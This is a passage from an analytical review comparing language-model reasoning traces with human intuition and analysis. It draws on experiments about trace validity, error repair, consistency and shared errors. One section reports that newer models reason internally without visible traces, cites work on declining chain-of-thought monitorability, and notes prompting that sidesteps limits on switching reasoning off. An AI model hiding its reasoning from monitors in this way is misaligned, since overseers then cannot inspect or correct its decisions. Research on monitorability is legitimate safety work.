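However, besides removing the slips, this comparison treats the judgments of film strips and bar graphs as perfectly consistent, which they were not. On aesthetics, where the slips had done almost no harm, the count rose from 3 to 14, and the rise must come almost entirely from crediting the engineers with consistency they lacked. Their knowledge was often as good when they judged by eye as when they wrote a formula. But we can't tell from these figures whether a formula without slips would have beaten the judgments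 they actually made, which is the comparison someone choosing between the two methods would need.

### Matching the thinking to the task

Hammond expected people to judge most accurately when their way of thinking suited the task, so neither mode would be best for every task. He and his colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first tested whether accuracy was higher when the display suited the topic, as when engineers judged aesthetics from film strips or capacity with a formula. The average correlation between suitability and accuracy was −.18, so the engineers did slightly worse with a suitable display, although the report describes this as weak support for the prediction. The predicted pattern appeared for capacity, was absent for safety and was reversed for aesthetics, where the formulas did well.

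They then compared the task index with the cognition index to test whether engineers were more accurate when their thinking was closer to the kind the task called for. Overall, as predicted, accuracy fell as the gap between the two indices grew, with an average correlation of about −.35. But when they looked at each topic separately, they again found the predicted order only for capacity.

Consistency could also explain the positive result. The cognition index includes it, and by the lens model equation greater consistency raises accuracy whether or not it suits the task. On topics that call for analysis, an engineer who became more consistent would both move closer to the task on the index and become more accurate. The correlation would then appear even if matching had no effect of its own.

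### Later tests of the theory

Hamm (1985), in *Moment by Moment Variation in the Cognitive Activity of Experts*, studied recordings of six of the engineers thinking aloud while they wrote their formulas. He coded each segment of speech for signs of intuition or analysis. The engineers moved back and forth between the two, even though writing a formula is the most analytic of the three conditions, and they used different modes for different parts of the job. When they worked on capacity, they were more analytic than when they worked on aesthetics, as the theory predicts, and they also switched modes more quickly. The formulas therefore can't be treated as products of pure analysis. This is some of the most direct evidence for quasi-rational thinking, but it comes from six people.

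Hamm also summarizes experiments in which the psychologist Howell and his colleagues varied 14 task features separately. The theory's predictions were usually right. Time pressure, for instance, made people more intuitive when they had to combine information or decide when to stop collecting it, but not in more complicated tasks, such as allocating resources in an emergency. Hamm suggests that people may switch modes several times during a long task, so that a single score for the whole task hides the changes.

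People also differ in ways that the task does not explain. In a doctoral thesis, *Metacognition and Decision Making*, Schaefer (2003) built eight versions of a learning task to encourage either intuition or analysis, and measured how well participants could assess their own thinking. Performance was related to both the version of the task and this ability.

Some evidence supports mixing the modes on purpose. Dhami and Mumpower cite a 1990 paper by Blattberg and Hoch, who combined managers' intuitive forecasts with those of a statistical model. The combination repeatedly did better than either alone in five forecasting tasks. However, this combines a person's forecast with a formula's, while Hammond was mainly concerned with mixtures within one person's thinking.

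*Cognitive adaptation and its consequences* (Dunwoody et al., 2000) reports the later experiment that bears most directly on error distributions. Participants combined several cues to assess a threat. Some saw the information as icons and others as numbers, and the researchers also varied the underlying structure of the task. The icons made people more intuitive, as the theory predicts, but the changes in structure did not have the predicted effect. The researchers attribute this partly to the complexity of the task and partly to participants settling for answers that were good enough.

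Accuracy in this experiment depended on how analytically people thought, not on whether their thinking matched the task. Dhami and Mumpower list the experiment among the evidence for matching, but Dunwoody and his colleagues, who ran it, reported the opposite. They suspect that their tasks favored analysis because they were numerical.

The prediction about errors did better. Analysis produced an error distribution with higher kurtosis than intuition did, as Brunswik's contrast implies. However, a heavier tail doesn't necessarily mean more large errors. The more analytic participants were also more accurate, so their heavier tails may have come mostly from having more answers that were nearly right.

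## Whether a model's reasoning trace is analysis in the human sense

A model that writes out its steps looks a lot like an engineer writing a formula, so we might expect it to err in the same way: usually not at all, and occasionally by a wide margin. The argument from people to models needs four premises:

- A trace applies explicit rules to exact symbols, like a calculation on paper.
- Each step depends on earlier steps, so one slip spreads through the rest.
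- The model seldom catches its slips.
- A direct answer blends many cues with some noise, so it is usually a little wrong and rarely very wrong.

If direct answers are not like that, the two modes may not differ in the way Brunswik described, however closely a trace resembles human calculation. Even if they do, the large errors could be too rare to matter if models catch nearly all their slips.

### Valid steps and correct answers

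Most traces are in ordinary language, so their steps are hard to check automatically. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) by using computer-generated maths problems, which let a program check whether each step used the right quantities. They trained a small model from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, each with a valid worked solution, and tested it on new problems of up to 23.

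The model's correct answers almost always came with valid traces on problems of the length it had trained on. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. In more than half of those invalid traces, the arithmetic was right but the model had calculated some quantity from the wrong inputs, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the error.

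The researchers trained another model on solutions swapped between unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered nearly every problem with up to four operations, so it must have worked out those answers without relying on the steps it wrote. On longer problems, its accuracy fell to 30% at 11 operations and 20% at 15, where the normally trained model scored 98.8% and a model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

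Long problems therefore seem to require a relevant trace, but not necessarily a valid one. A third model, trained on lightly scrambled solutions, did about as well as the normal one at every length, although none of its traces passed the check. Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model. Their models are also very small by current standards, with 124 million parameters, and were trained only on this kind of problem.

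A trace may also continue after the answer is settled. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off the traces of five reasoning models after three-quarters of their length and had each model write the rest again. When the original answer was correct, the new ending led to the same answer between 45% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. Rates near the top of that range are indirect evidence that the answer was already fixed, because the model may still have had work to do and done it correctly both times.

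Judging from these experiments, traces are most like human calculation when the problem is of a familiar kind but too long to solve without writing anything down. On short problems the model may not need the steps it writes, and on unfamiliar problems the steps are more often invalid.

### How a slip spreads

One problem in the paper by Puduppully and colleagues asks how many organs the manatees in a salt marsh have. There are 21 manatees. Each has 18 of one organ and as many of another as there are manatees in the marsh, which makes 39 organs per manatee and 819 in total. (The original problem keeps only the remainder after division by 23, but ordinary arithmetic is clearer here.) If a model miscounts the manatees as 20, it will calculate 20 of the second organ, 38 organs per manatee and 760 in total. All three later results are wrong, but the final answer is only 7% too low. If the model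 counts correctly but adds 21 and 39 in the last step instead of multiplying them, it gets 60, which is too low by a factor of almost 14.

When steps depend on one another, a mistake in one is likely to reach the final answer, but the size of the resulting error depends on the kind of mistake. Similarly, a wrong weight in the highway engineers' formulas did little harm when the other terms could compensate for it.

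The more steps a model takes, the more likely it is to slip. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, its slips are independent, and any slip it doesn't repair makes the answer wrong. Without repairs, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, after 20 steps and 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, after 200. If the model repairs four slips in five, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance rises to 96% after 20 steps and 67% after 200. In general, the chance is (1 − *s*(1 − *c*))ⁿ, where *s* is the slip rate, *c* is the share of slips repaired and *n* is the number of steps.

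| Slips caught | Correct after 20 steps | Correct after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 13% |
| Four in five | 96% | 67% |
| Nineteen in twenty | 99% | 90% |

Catching slips matters much more in a long trace. At 20 steps, a model that catches 80% of its slips gains 14 percentage points over one that catches none, and at 200 steps it gains 54 points.

Real slips are less regular than this. The normally trained model scored 98.8% at 15 operations, which implies a slip in about 0.08% of operations by the same formula with no repairs. At that rate it should have scored about 98% at 23 operations. It scored 58.0%, which implies a slip rate of 2.3%, almost thirty times as high. The model had more steps to complete on problems longer than those it had trained on, and it was also worse at each step. A slip rate measured on familiar problems can therefore be far too low for longer ones.

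### How often models catch a slip

DeepSeek's reasoning model solved most of the competition problems it was given, with traces thousands of tokens long. That would be hard to explain if it made errors in 1% of its steps and corrected none, so such models either make errors much less often or correct a good share of them.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) looked for repaired errors in 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to mark failures in each trace, such as invalid inferences, misread questions and skipped steps. They then calculated how often traces with at least one failure still ended in the correct answer, and compared "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length, with ordinary ones.

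| Benchmark | Thinking models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (puzzles with images) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (expert knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On three of the six benchmarks, thinking models recovered from mistakes more than twice as often as ordinary models, but they sometimes made more mistakes to begin with. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o found logical failures in 51.1% of the thinking models' traces and 41.4% of the ordinary models' traces. On LogiQA2, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate overall, because they took more shortcuts and the shortcuts tended to work.

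These recovery rates are well below four in five, but they don't exactly measure the share of slips the model caught. The list of failures includes lucky guesses, which Nyandwi and colleagues define as correct answers with wrong reasoning. These raise the recovery rate even though the model repaired nothing. Traces with several slips lower it, because the model has to repair every slip that matters. If every flawed trace had three such slips, a model that caught 74% of them would recover about 41% of the time. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer while judging, so it may have been more likely to find fault with traces that ended in a wrong answer.

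Taken at face value, a 41% catch rate would raise the accuracy of the 200-step trace from 13% to only 30%. The premise that models seldom catch their slips is therefore too strong for thinking models on maths, but a long trace would still leave many slips uncorrected unless slips were rare to begin with. The ordinary models in this comparison also wrote out their reasoning, so the difference reflects training rather than the presence of a trace.

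The traces that Iwase and colleagues cut short also bear on repairs. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, when the original answer was wrong, the rewritten ending led to the same answer 14% to 62% of the time, and less than half the time in 17 of the 20. Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones in every combination, by 7 to 60 percentage points.

If most wrong answers came from an early mistake that the model could not later correct, we would expect them to recur more often than that. Many errors must still have been avoidable at the three-quarter mark, because the model either had not yet made the mistake or could still correct it. However, a changed answer could still be wrong. Iwase and colleagues also averaged only over problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This excludes the problems it always gets wrong, where its wrong answers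 may be most stable.

These figures don't measure which kinds of errors models correct. If a model corrects absurd errors more often than plausible ones, it would remove the largest errors first, and the remaining errors would be smaller than Brunswik's contrast implies. If it mostly corrects small arithmetic mistakes but not wrong methods, the remaining errors would be larger.

People who read a trace could catch errors the model misses, but they are not reliable either. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about a scene. They had introduced an error into some of the explanations. Readers flagged an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of those without an error.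 A confident tone made readers less likely to notice a problem.

Missing steps were also the most common error in the unedited traces that Park and colleagues examined, and the models they tried as checkers had trouble spotting them too. Readers might do better on calculations, which are easier to check than moral arguments. But the invalid maths traces with flawless arithmetic suggest that some errors there would also be easy to overlook.

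### What counts as a direct answer

Researchers who want a direct answer usually ask the model for one, but many models don't comply. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and show no working under any circumstances. The models still answered at length (in more than 16 tokens) a third of the time. With the milder wording of the main experiment, they did so 43% of the time on average on each of two maths benchmarks. On one of these, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

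A long answer does not always contain reasoning. A language model acting as judge found a step toward the solution in about two-thirds of the long maths answers, and most of the others only added text, such as a restatement of the question. But long answers were much more accurate than direct ones. On MATH-500, they were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models scored 17.7% when the researchers forced a direct answer by writing its opening words and stopping the model at most 16 tokens later, and 46.9% when told to reason step by step.

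Asking for a direct answer and forcing one produced very different results for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues tested separately with its reasoning mode off. On numerical MATH-500 questions, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request and by 16.0 points over forced answers. When asked for the answer alone, it responded at length to 79% of the questions. Turning off the reasoning mode, as in a same-weights comparison, therefore doesn't guarantee a direct answer.

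Only four of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed constrained the direct answer. The models wrote more on harder questions, so an unconstrained baseline contains traces precisely where direct answers would do worst. Such a baseline will tend to hide the trace's effect on the distribution of errors as well as on accuracy, whether the trace removes large errors or adds them.

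Forcing a model to stop after a few words may also make it fail in ways it wouldn't in normal use, and one model's answers changed unusually when the researchers began its reply. Still, the accuracy of forced answers barely changed with the wording of the request, while the accuracy of requested answers rose and fell with how often the models wrote at length.

Older models were easier to study in this respect. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski made an early attempt to apply the idea of intuition to language models in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave OpenAI's models 150 new puzzles, some of them variants of the bat-and-ball problem. One version of GPT-3 answered all of them without writing any steps, but it wrote steps every time when the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem".

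| GPT-3's answers | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 28% |
| The tempting wrong answer | 80% | 29% |
| Some other wrong answer | 15% | 43% |

Hagendorff and colleagues called the tempting answers intuitive, in the dual-process sense. By Brunswik's standard, they look more like mistakes of analysis, as people's 10-cent answers do. With reasoning, the model gave the tempting answer less often but frequently chose or carried out a method badly, so it was more accurate and its errors were more varied. The researchers sorted answers into categories, so their results don't show how far off the new errors were. The puzzles were also designed to contain traps, and other questions may not produce so many identical mistakes.

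### Reasoning without a visible trace

Hagendorff and colleagues argued that the models of the time had no means of deliberating internally, so a direct answer could only come from something like intuition. That argument is much weaker for the models of late 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

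*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives more detailed results from September 2026 ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a trace). The experimenters told GPT-6 Astra to give the answer as its first token, and at the low reasoning setting it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Such an instruction partly gets around the restrictions that prevent outsiders from turning reasoning off.

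The model got all 500 arithmetic problems right and made no errors on chains of up to ten dependent lookups. On competition maths it scored 77%, compared with 39% for the earlier GPT-5.5. It still struggled with some puzzles that require a longer search, solving only 31% of the sudokus. The experimenters estimated its overall time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people that long. This estimate is rough, because so many tests had become too easy that the experimenters added ten imaginary benchmarks and assumed the model would score zero on them.

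These results are a serious problem for the premise that a direct answer is a noisy blend of cues, because such a blend would seldom be exact. By the error-based definition that the Uppsala psychologists use, the model's direct arithmetic counts as analysis, even though it writes down no steps. The experimenters also remarked informally that its outputs barely varied, which doesn't fit the idea of noisy judgment.

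In another test, they added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, and accuracy rose by 12 points even though the numbers contained nothing about the problem. Extra tokens let a model do more internal computation before it answers. Some of the benefit of an ordinary trace may come from this computation rather than from the rules and symbols a reader can see.

Hidden reasoning is likely to increase as models improve. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without a trace when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining and cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped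 transformer runs the same layers several times, so it can perform more sequential steps before writing a token.

Comparing traces with direct answers in a model like this may mean comparing written analysis with unwritten analysis. The premise about noisy cues could still hold for judgments with no formula, such as pricing a lottery or rating a road's safety, where people too are usually a little off. Maths benchmarks that score answers only as right or wrong can't show whether it does.

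## Whether reasoning makes decisions more consistent

A calculation gives the same result each time it is repeated, whatever the order of the figures in the question. If a trace works like a calculation, it should make a model's decisions more repeatable and more invariant to how the question is presented. But a trace also puts thousands of randomly drawn tokens between the question and the answer, which could make two runs less alike. Psychologists test people for these two properties separately, as test-retest reliability and parallel-forms reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models.

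So far, researchers have found clearer gains in invariance than in repeatability.

### Choosing between gambles

Some of the largest gains appear in risky choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 language models and 360 people in the United States to choose between two gambles. Six of the 20 were intermediate training versions of one open model family. There were three pairs of gambles:

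| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a probability of 33% | 96 with a probability of 34% | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 5,000 with a probability of 80% | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 7 with a probability of 10% | 4 with a probability of 20% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. The researchers presented the options in both orders, and either stated the odds or showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Further variations brought the total to 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1.

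The researchers compared the answers with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. The correlations ranged from .86 to 1 for three commercial reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and were below .5 for four models that the researchers class as conversational, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For people, the correlation was only .14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the higher average payoff.

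Swapping the two options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. The two groups differed less in repeatability, which Ge and colleagues measured by how often a model gave its more common answer over the ten queries. All the models did fairly well on this measure, and the reasoning models did somewhat better than the rest.

Conversational models were also more sensitive than people to whether a question involved gains or losses. The researchers found this surprising, but the way they measured consistency may explain it. A chooser counts as consistent for taking A when the amounts are gains and B when they are losses, or the reverse. Many people prefer a sure gain to a gamble and a gamble to a sure loss. On the second pair, they would count as consistent while choosing the option with the worse average payoff both times.

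The reasoning models' invariance to order makes sense if they calculate the average payoff, which doesn't depend on the order of the options. In the first pair the two averages differ by about 1%, which is hard to notice without doing the sum. When the researchers replaced the odds with a list of past payoffs, so that a model had to estimate the odds first, all the commercial models chose less like the imaginary chooser. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. It was also large for most of the open reasoning models, so some of their consistency depended on having exact figures in the question.

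Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for a general claim about decisions. The correlations also give little information about the size of the remaining errors. Choosing the wrong gamble lowers the average payoff by 0.36 in the first pair and by 500 in the second.

### Training or trace

The reasoning models in this experiment differ from the conversational ones in much more than the trace. To narrow down the cause, Ge and colleagues compared pairs of open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical variant, or the "Instruct" and "Think" versions of Olmo-3-7B. In each pair, the version trained for mathematical reasoning came much closer to maximizing the average payoff. They concluded that this training is a key difference between reasoning and conversational models. If so, the trace may be a by-product of the training that makes a model consistent, rather than the cause of its consistency.

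Intermediate versions of Olmo-3-7B complicate this explanation. The thinking version was first trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After this stage, it already behaved almost like the finished thinking model when the questions stated the odds. Ge and colleagues suggest that the thinking and conversational versions diverge mainly at this stage. But the conversational version started from the thinking version's weights at that point, so it had already had the reasoning training before further training turned it into a typical conversational model. Either the later training erased the habit of calculating, or the model still needed a trace to calculate. Comparing the same weights with and without a trace would help to separate these possibilities.

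Asking a model to explain its choice doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Ge and colleagues told the models to reply with only a letter, with a letter and one sentence of explanation, or with a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Asking for one sentence brought most models closer to maximizing the average payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. The researchers did not separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it. An explanation that comes after the letter can't have influenced it, so some of the effect may come from the wording of the request.

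The economics exam in *Wrong and More Confident* included a similar request. Adding "Provide a complete explanation" raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but the models' consistency over five rounds rose by only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. This comparison probably understates the effect of explaining, because 58% of the responses included an explanation without being asked for one.

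### Models that judge texts

Developers often use language models as judges, to decide which of two answers to a question is better. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran small Qwen3 models in this role with thinking on and off. They then changed something that should not affect the verdict and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. These are the results for the largest of the models, with 4 billion parameters:

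| What the researchers changed | Same verdict, thinking off | Same verdict, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A label such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" on an answer | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| A mention of the author's gender, race or health | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
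| Extra length in the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking helped in all six cases, and the average rose from about 85% to 91%. Because the weights were the same with and without thinking, this is better evidence than the gamble results that the trace itself makes a model more invariant. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) describes how models can keep thinking when told not to, so the true effect may be larger.

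Some of the gain follows directly from higher accuracy. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, thinking raised the judge's accuracy from 77% to 96%. A judge that always picks one of the two answers, and is right 96% of the time over both orders, can change its verdict on at most 8% of the pairs. So we can't tell from these figures how invariant the judge is when it is wrong. The scores also mix invariance with repeatability, because the judge sampled its tokens at random in both modes, and some verdicts would have changed between two runs of the same prompt.

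Another experiment with judges appears to show a large gain in repeatability. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score texts from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability they gave each possible score. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution was 0.82 points when it scored directly and 0.31 points when it wrote a brief explanation first (.103 and .039 with the scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

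The narrower distributions were often less useful. Wang and colleagues checked whether models gave a higher average score to the text that people preferred. Scoring without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. The difference was small for GPT-4o, which was 88.0% accurate without reasoning and 87.4% with it on one benchmark when it scored each text separately. It was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. The researchers think that a direct score preserves the model's uncertainty, including slight preferences, which the model loses when it commits to one line of reasoning. Reasoning usually helped when models had to name the better text without giving scores.

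The narrower distribution also says little about repeatability. For each text the model wrote a single trace, always taking the most likely token, and the researchers measured the spread of possible scores after that trace. A different trace might have led to an equally narrow distribution around another score. If a model draws its traces at random, the total variance of its scores is

variance between runs = average variance after a trace + variance of the average score between traces

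The experiment measured only the first term. Suppose GPT-4o's average figures describe one typical text. Direct scores have a variance of 0.82², or about 0.67, and scores after a fixed trace have a variance of 0.31², or about 0.10. If the average score differed from trace to trace with a standard deviation of more than 0.76 points, the judge's scores would be less repeatable with reasoning than without it. To measure that spread, an experimenter would have to generate many traces for the same text.

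### Asking the same question again

Experiments that do draw a new trace each time have found no general improvement in repeatability. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 1,192 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, asking each question three times with thinking and three times without, at a temperature of 0.8. Thinking lowered the consistency of the answers by 8.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, and improved accuracy only slightly.

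Thinking can reduce consistency more when AI agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in their data. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), two runs of the same task agreed in 90% to 99% of cases without thinking and in 65% to 94% with it, except with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where agreement rose from 77% to 81%. Thinking made the same model less consistent on scans, so the effect seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

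Moral judgments changed much less. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios, three times with thinking on and three times with it off or at its lowest setting. No model, in either mode, varied its verdict between runs on more than seven scenarios, so there was little room for thinking to improve consistency.

Madur also reworded ten scenarios to test whether the models' verdicts changed. Thinking made no model more consistent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matching verdicts to nine. When he varied details such as race, age or occupation in ten other scenarios, thinking made three of the five models more consistent and none less. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, from three inconsistent scenarios to one. Differences of one or two scenarios are weak evidence either way. The average amount of thinking per answer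 also ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

A model can also become more accurate without becoming much more dependable. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested models on 100 puzzles that most adults would find trivial, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. He counted a model as consistent on a puzzle only if it was right on every run. (He describes ten runs per puzzle, but his totals of 300 responses for each model imply three.)

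| Model | Correct responses | Puzzles right on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 74.0% | 64% |

With thinking, GPT-5.4 gave ten more correct responses out of 300, but it solved only one more puzzle on every run. Most of its net gain came on puzzles that it still got wrong on at least one run. Claude Opus 4.6 gained three percentage points in both the share of correct responses and the share of puzzles solved on every run. With 100 puzzles, these differences are too small to support a firm conclusion about either model.

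*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores on whole benchmarks vary between runs, which is slightly different from how consistent individual decisions are. It tested ten prompting methods with one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, running each method 30 times on six benchmarks. On its measure, variation was 3.91 for direct answers and 2.71 for step-by-step reasoning. It was highest, at 8.11, for self-consistency, a method that draws several traces and takes the most common answer. This is odd because voting should even out random differences. One possible reason is that the benchmarks include writing sonnets and code, where two attempts are rarely identical, so voting has little effect.

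When Potatmitis and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of three newer models, the models used more tokens, but their scores became neither reliably better nor less variable. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

However, a model's score can stay the same while its answers change. A model that gets a different half of the questions right each time will score 50% on every run. The lower value for step-by-step reasoning therefore shows that the total score became steadier, but not whether individual answers did.

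### Irrelevant and misleading information

A model can ignore the order of two options fairly easily once it has read both. An irrelevant passage is harder to ignore, because the model has to work out that it is irrelevant. In the economics exam, 38 models answered 60 graduate-level problems with and without such a passage, typically 37 words long. The passages lowered their accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

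Models that reason by default fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, a loss of 11.4 points. Models with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%, a loss of 13.9 points. *Wrong and More Confident* concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance. But only five models had no reasoning mode, and the margin of error is wide. The results are compatible with reasoning reducing the loss by up to about 9 points or increasing it by about 3.

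The conclusion also depends on how we measure the loss. The reasoning models lost a smaller share of the answers they would otherwise have got right than the models without a reasoning mode did (17% versus 31%). But these are different models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the trace was responsible.

Agents face a more severe version of the same problem because their tools can fail or return misleading results. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added these faults and unclear or contradictory user instructions to existing agent tests. Performance fell by an average of 20.8% across 24 models. The researchers concluded that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, because thinking models lost proportionally more than the others in most settings. After reading the traces, they reported that reasoning models often treat a faulty result as an important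 clue and build an argument around it.

Their thinking and non-thinking groups contain different models, but they also tested several models in both modes. The table shows what share of its original success rate each model lost when the researchers added faults to its tools, calculated from their published scores. The first two columns of figures cover conversations with a user, and the last two cover searches for facts.

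| Model | Conversation, thinking off | Conversation, thinking on | Search, thinking off | Search, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 22% | 15% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% | 33% | 21% | 21% |
| GLM-4.6 | 35% | 25% | 17% | 23% |
| GLM-4.5 | 32% | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 47% | 29% | 19% |

In the conversations, four of the five models lost a smaller share with thinking on, two of them by about ten points. The searches showed no clear pattern. These pairs suggest that thinking sometimes helps an agent cope with faulty tools, an effect that the comparison between groups hides. But many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Tool faults also test more than invariance, because a failed tool may leave the agent without information it needs, so even an ideal agent might have to act differently.

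### Sixteen correct answers

Few experiments both vary the wording of a question and ask it repeatedly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did both with 544 easy questions, such as counting objects in a picture or sorting a list, in groups of four close variants. They sampled six answers to every question from each of 18 recent models, then used these to estimate how often a model would answer every variant in a group correctly on all four tries.

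The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of the groups. These figures overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because the test included only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly in earlier tests.

Even so, 85.8% is higher than we would expect if the errors were spread evenly. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each attempt at every question would get all 16 attempts right only 61% of the time. The errors must cluster on certain questions that the models repeatedly get wrong, while they answer most of the others correctly every time. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text and symbols, where a model can work from exact inputs.

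## Whether reasoning makes wrong answers agree

Asking a model the same question twice can reveal an error only if the answers differ. If both runs give the same wrong answer, the second seems to confirm the first.

### Agreement without accuracy

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when a model gives the same wrong answer at temperature zero and in all 15 further random samples. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions for nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model's errors were therefore more likely to be self-consistent.

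Repeated sampling is a poor way to catch these errors. One common method samples several answers and treats the first as doubtful if the samples differ in meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this method rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 88% of the time when the wrong answers varied, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

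High agreement can be misleading on hard questions too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed the work of 53 people on a graduate course, who drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. On these, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two smaller models that wrote out their reasoning on the same benchmark. On the questions where each model's answers agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B.

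Some of this agreement is on the option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, the content of the majority answer stayed the same in only 56% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Different models can also share an error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, about twice as often as expected from their general letter preferences. Tan and colleagues found less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But their questions were not multiple choice, and Llama may have answered many of the remaining questions correctly.

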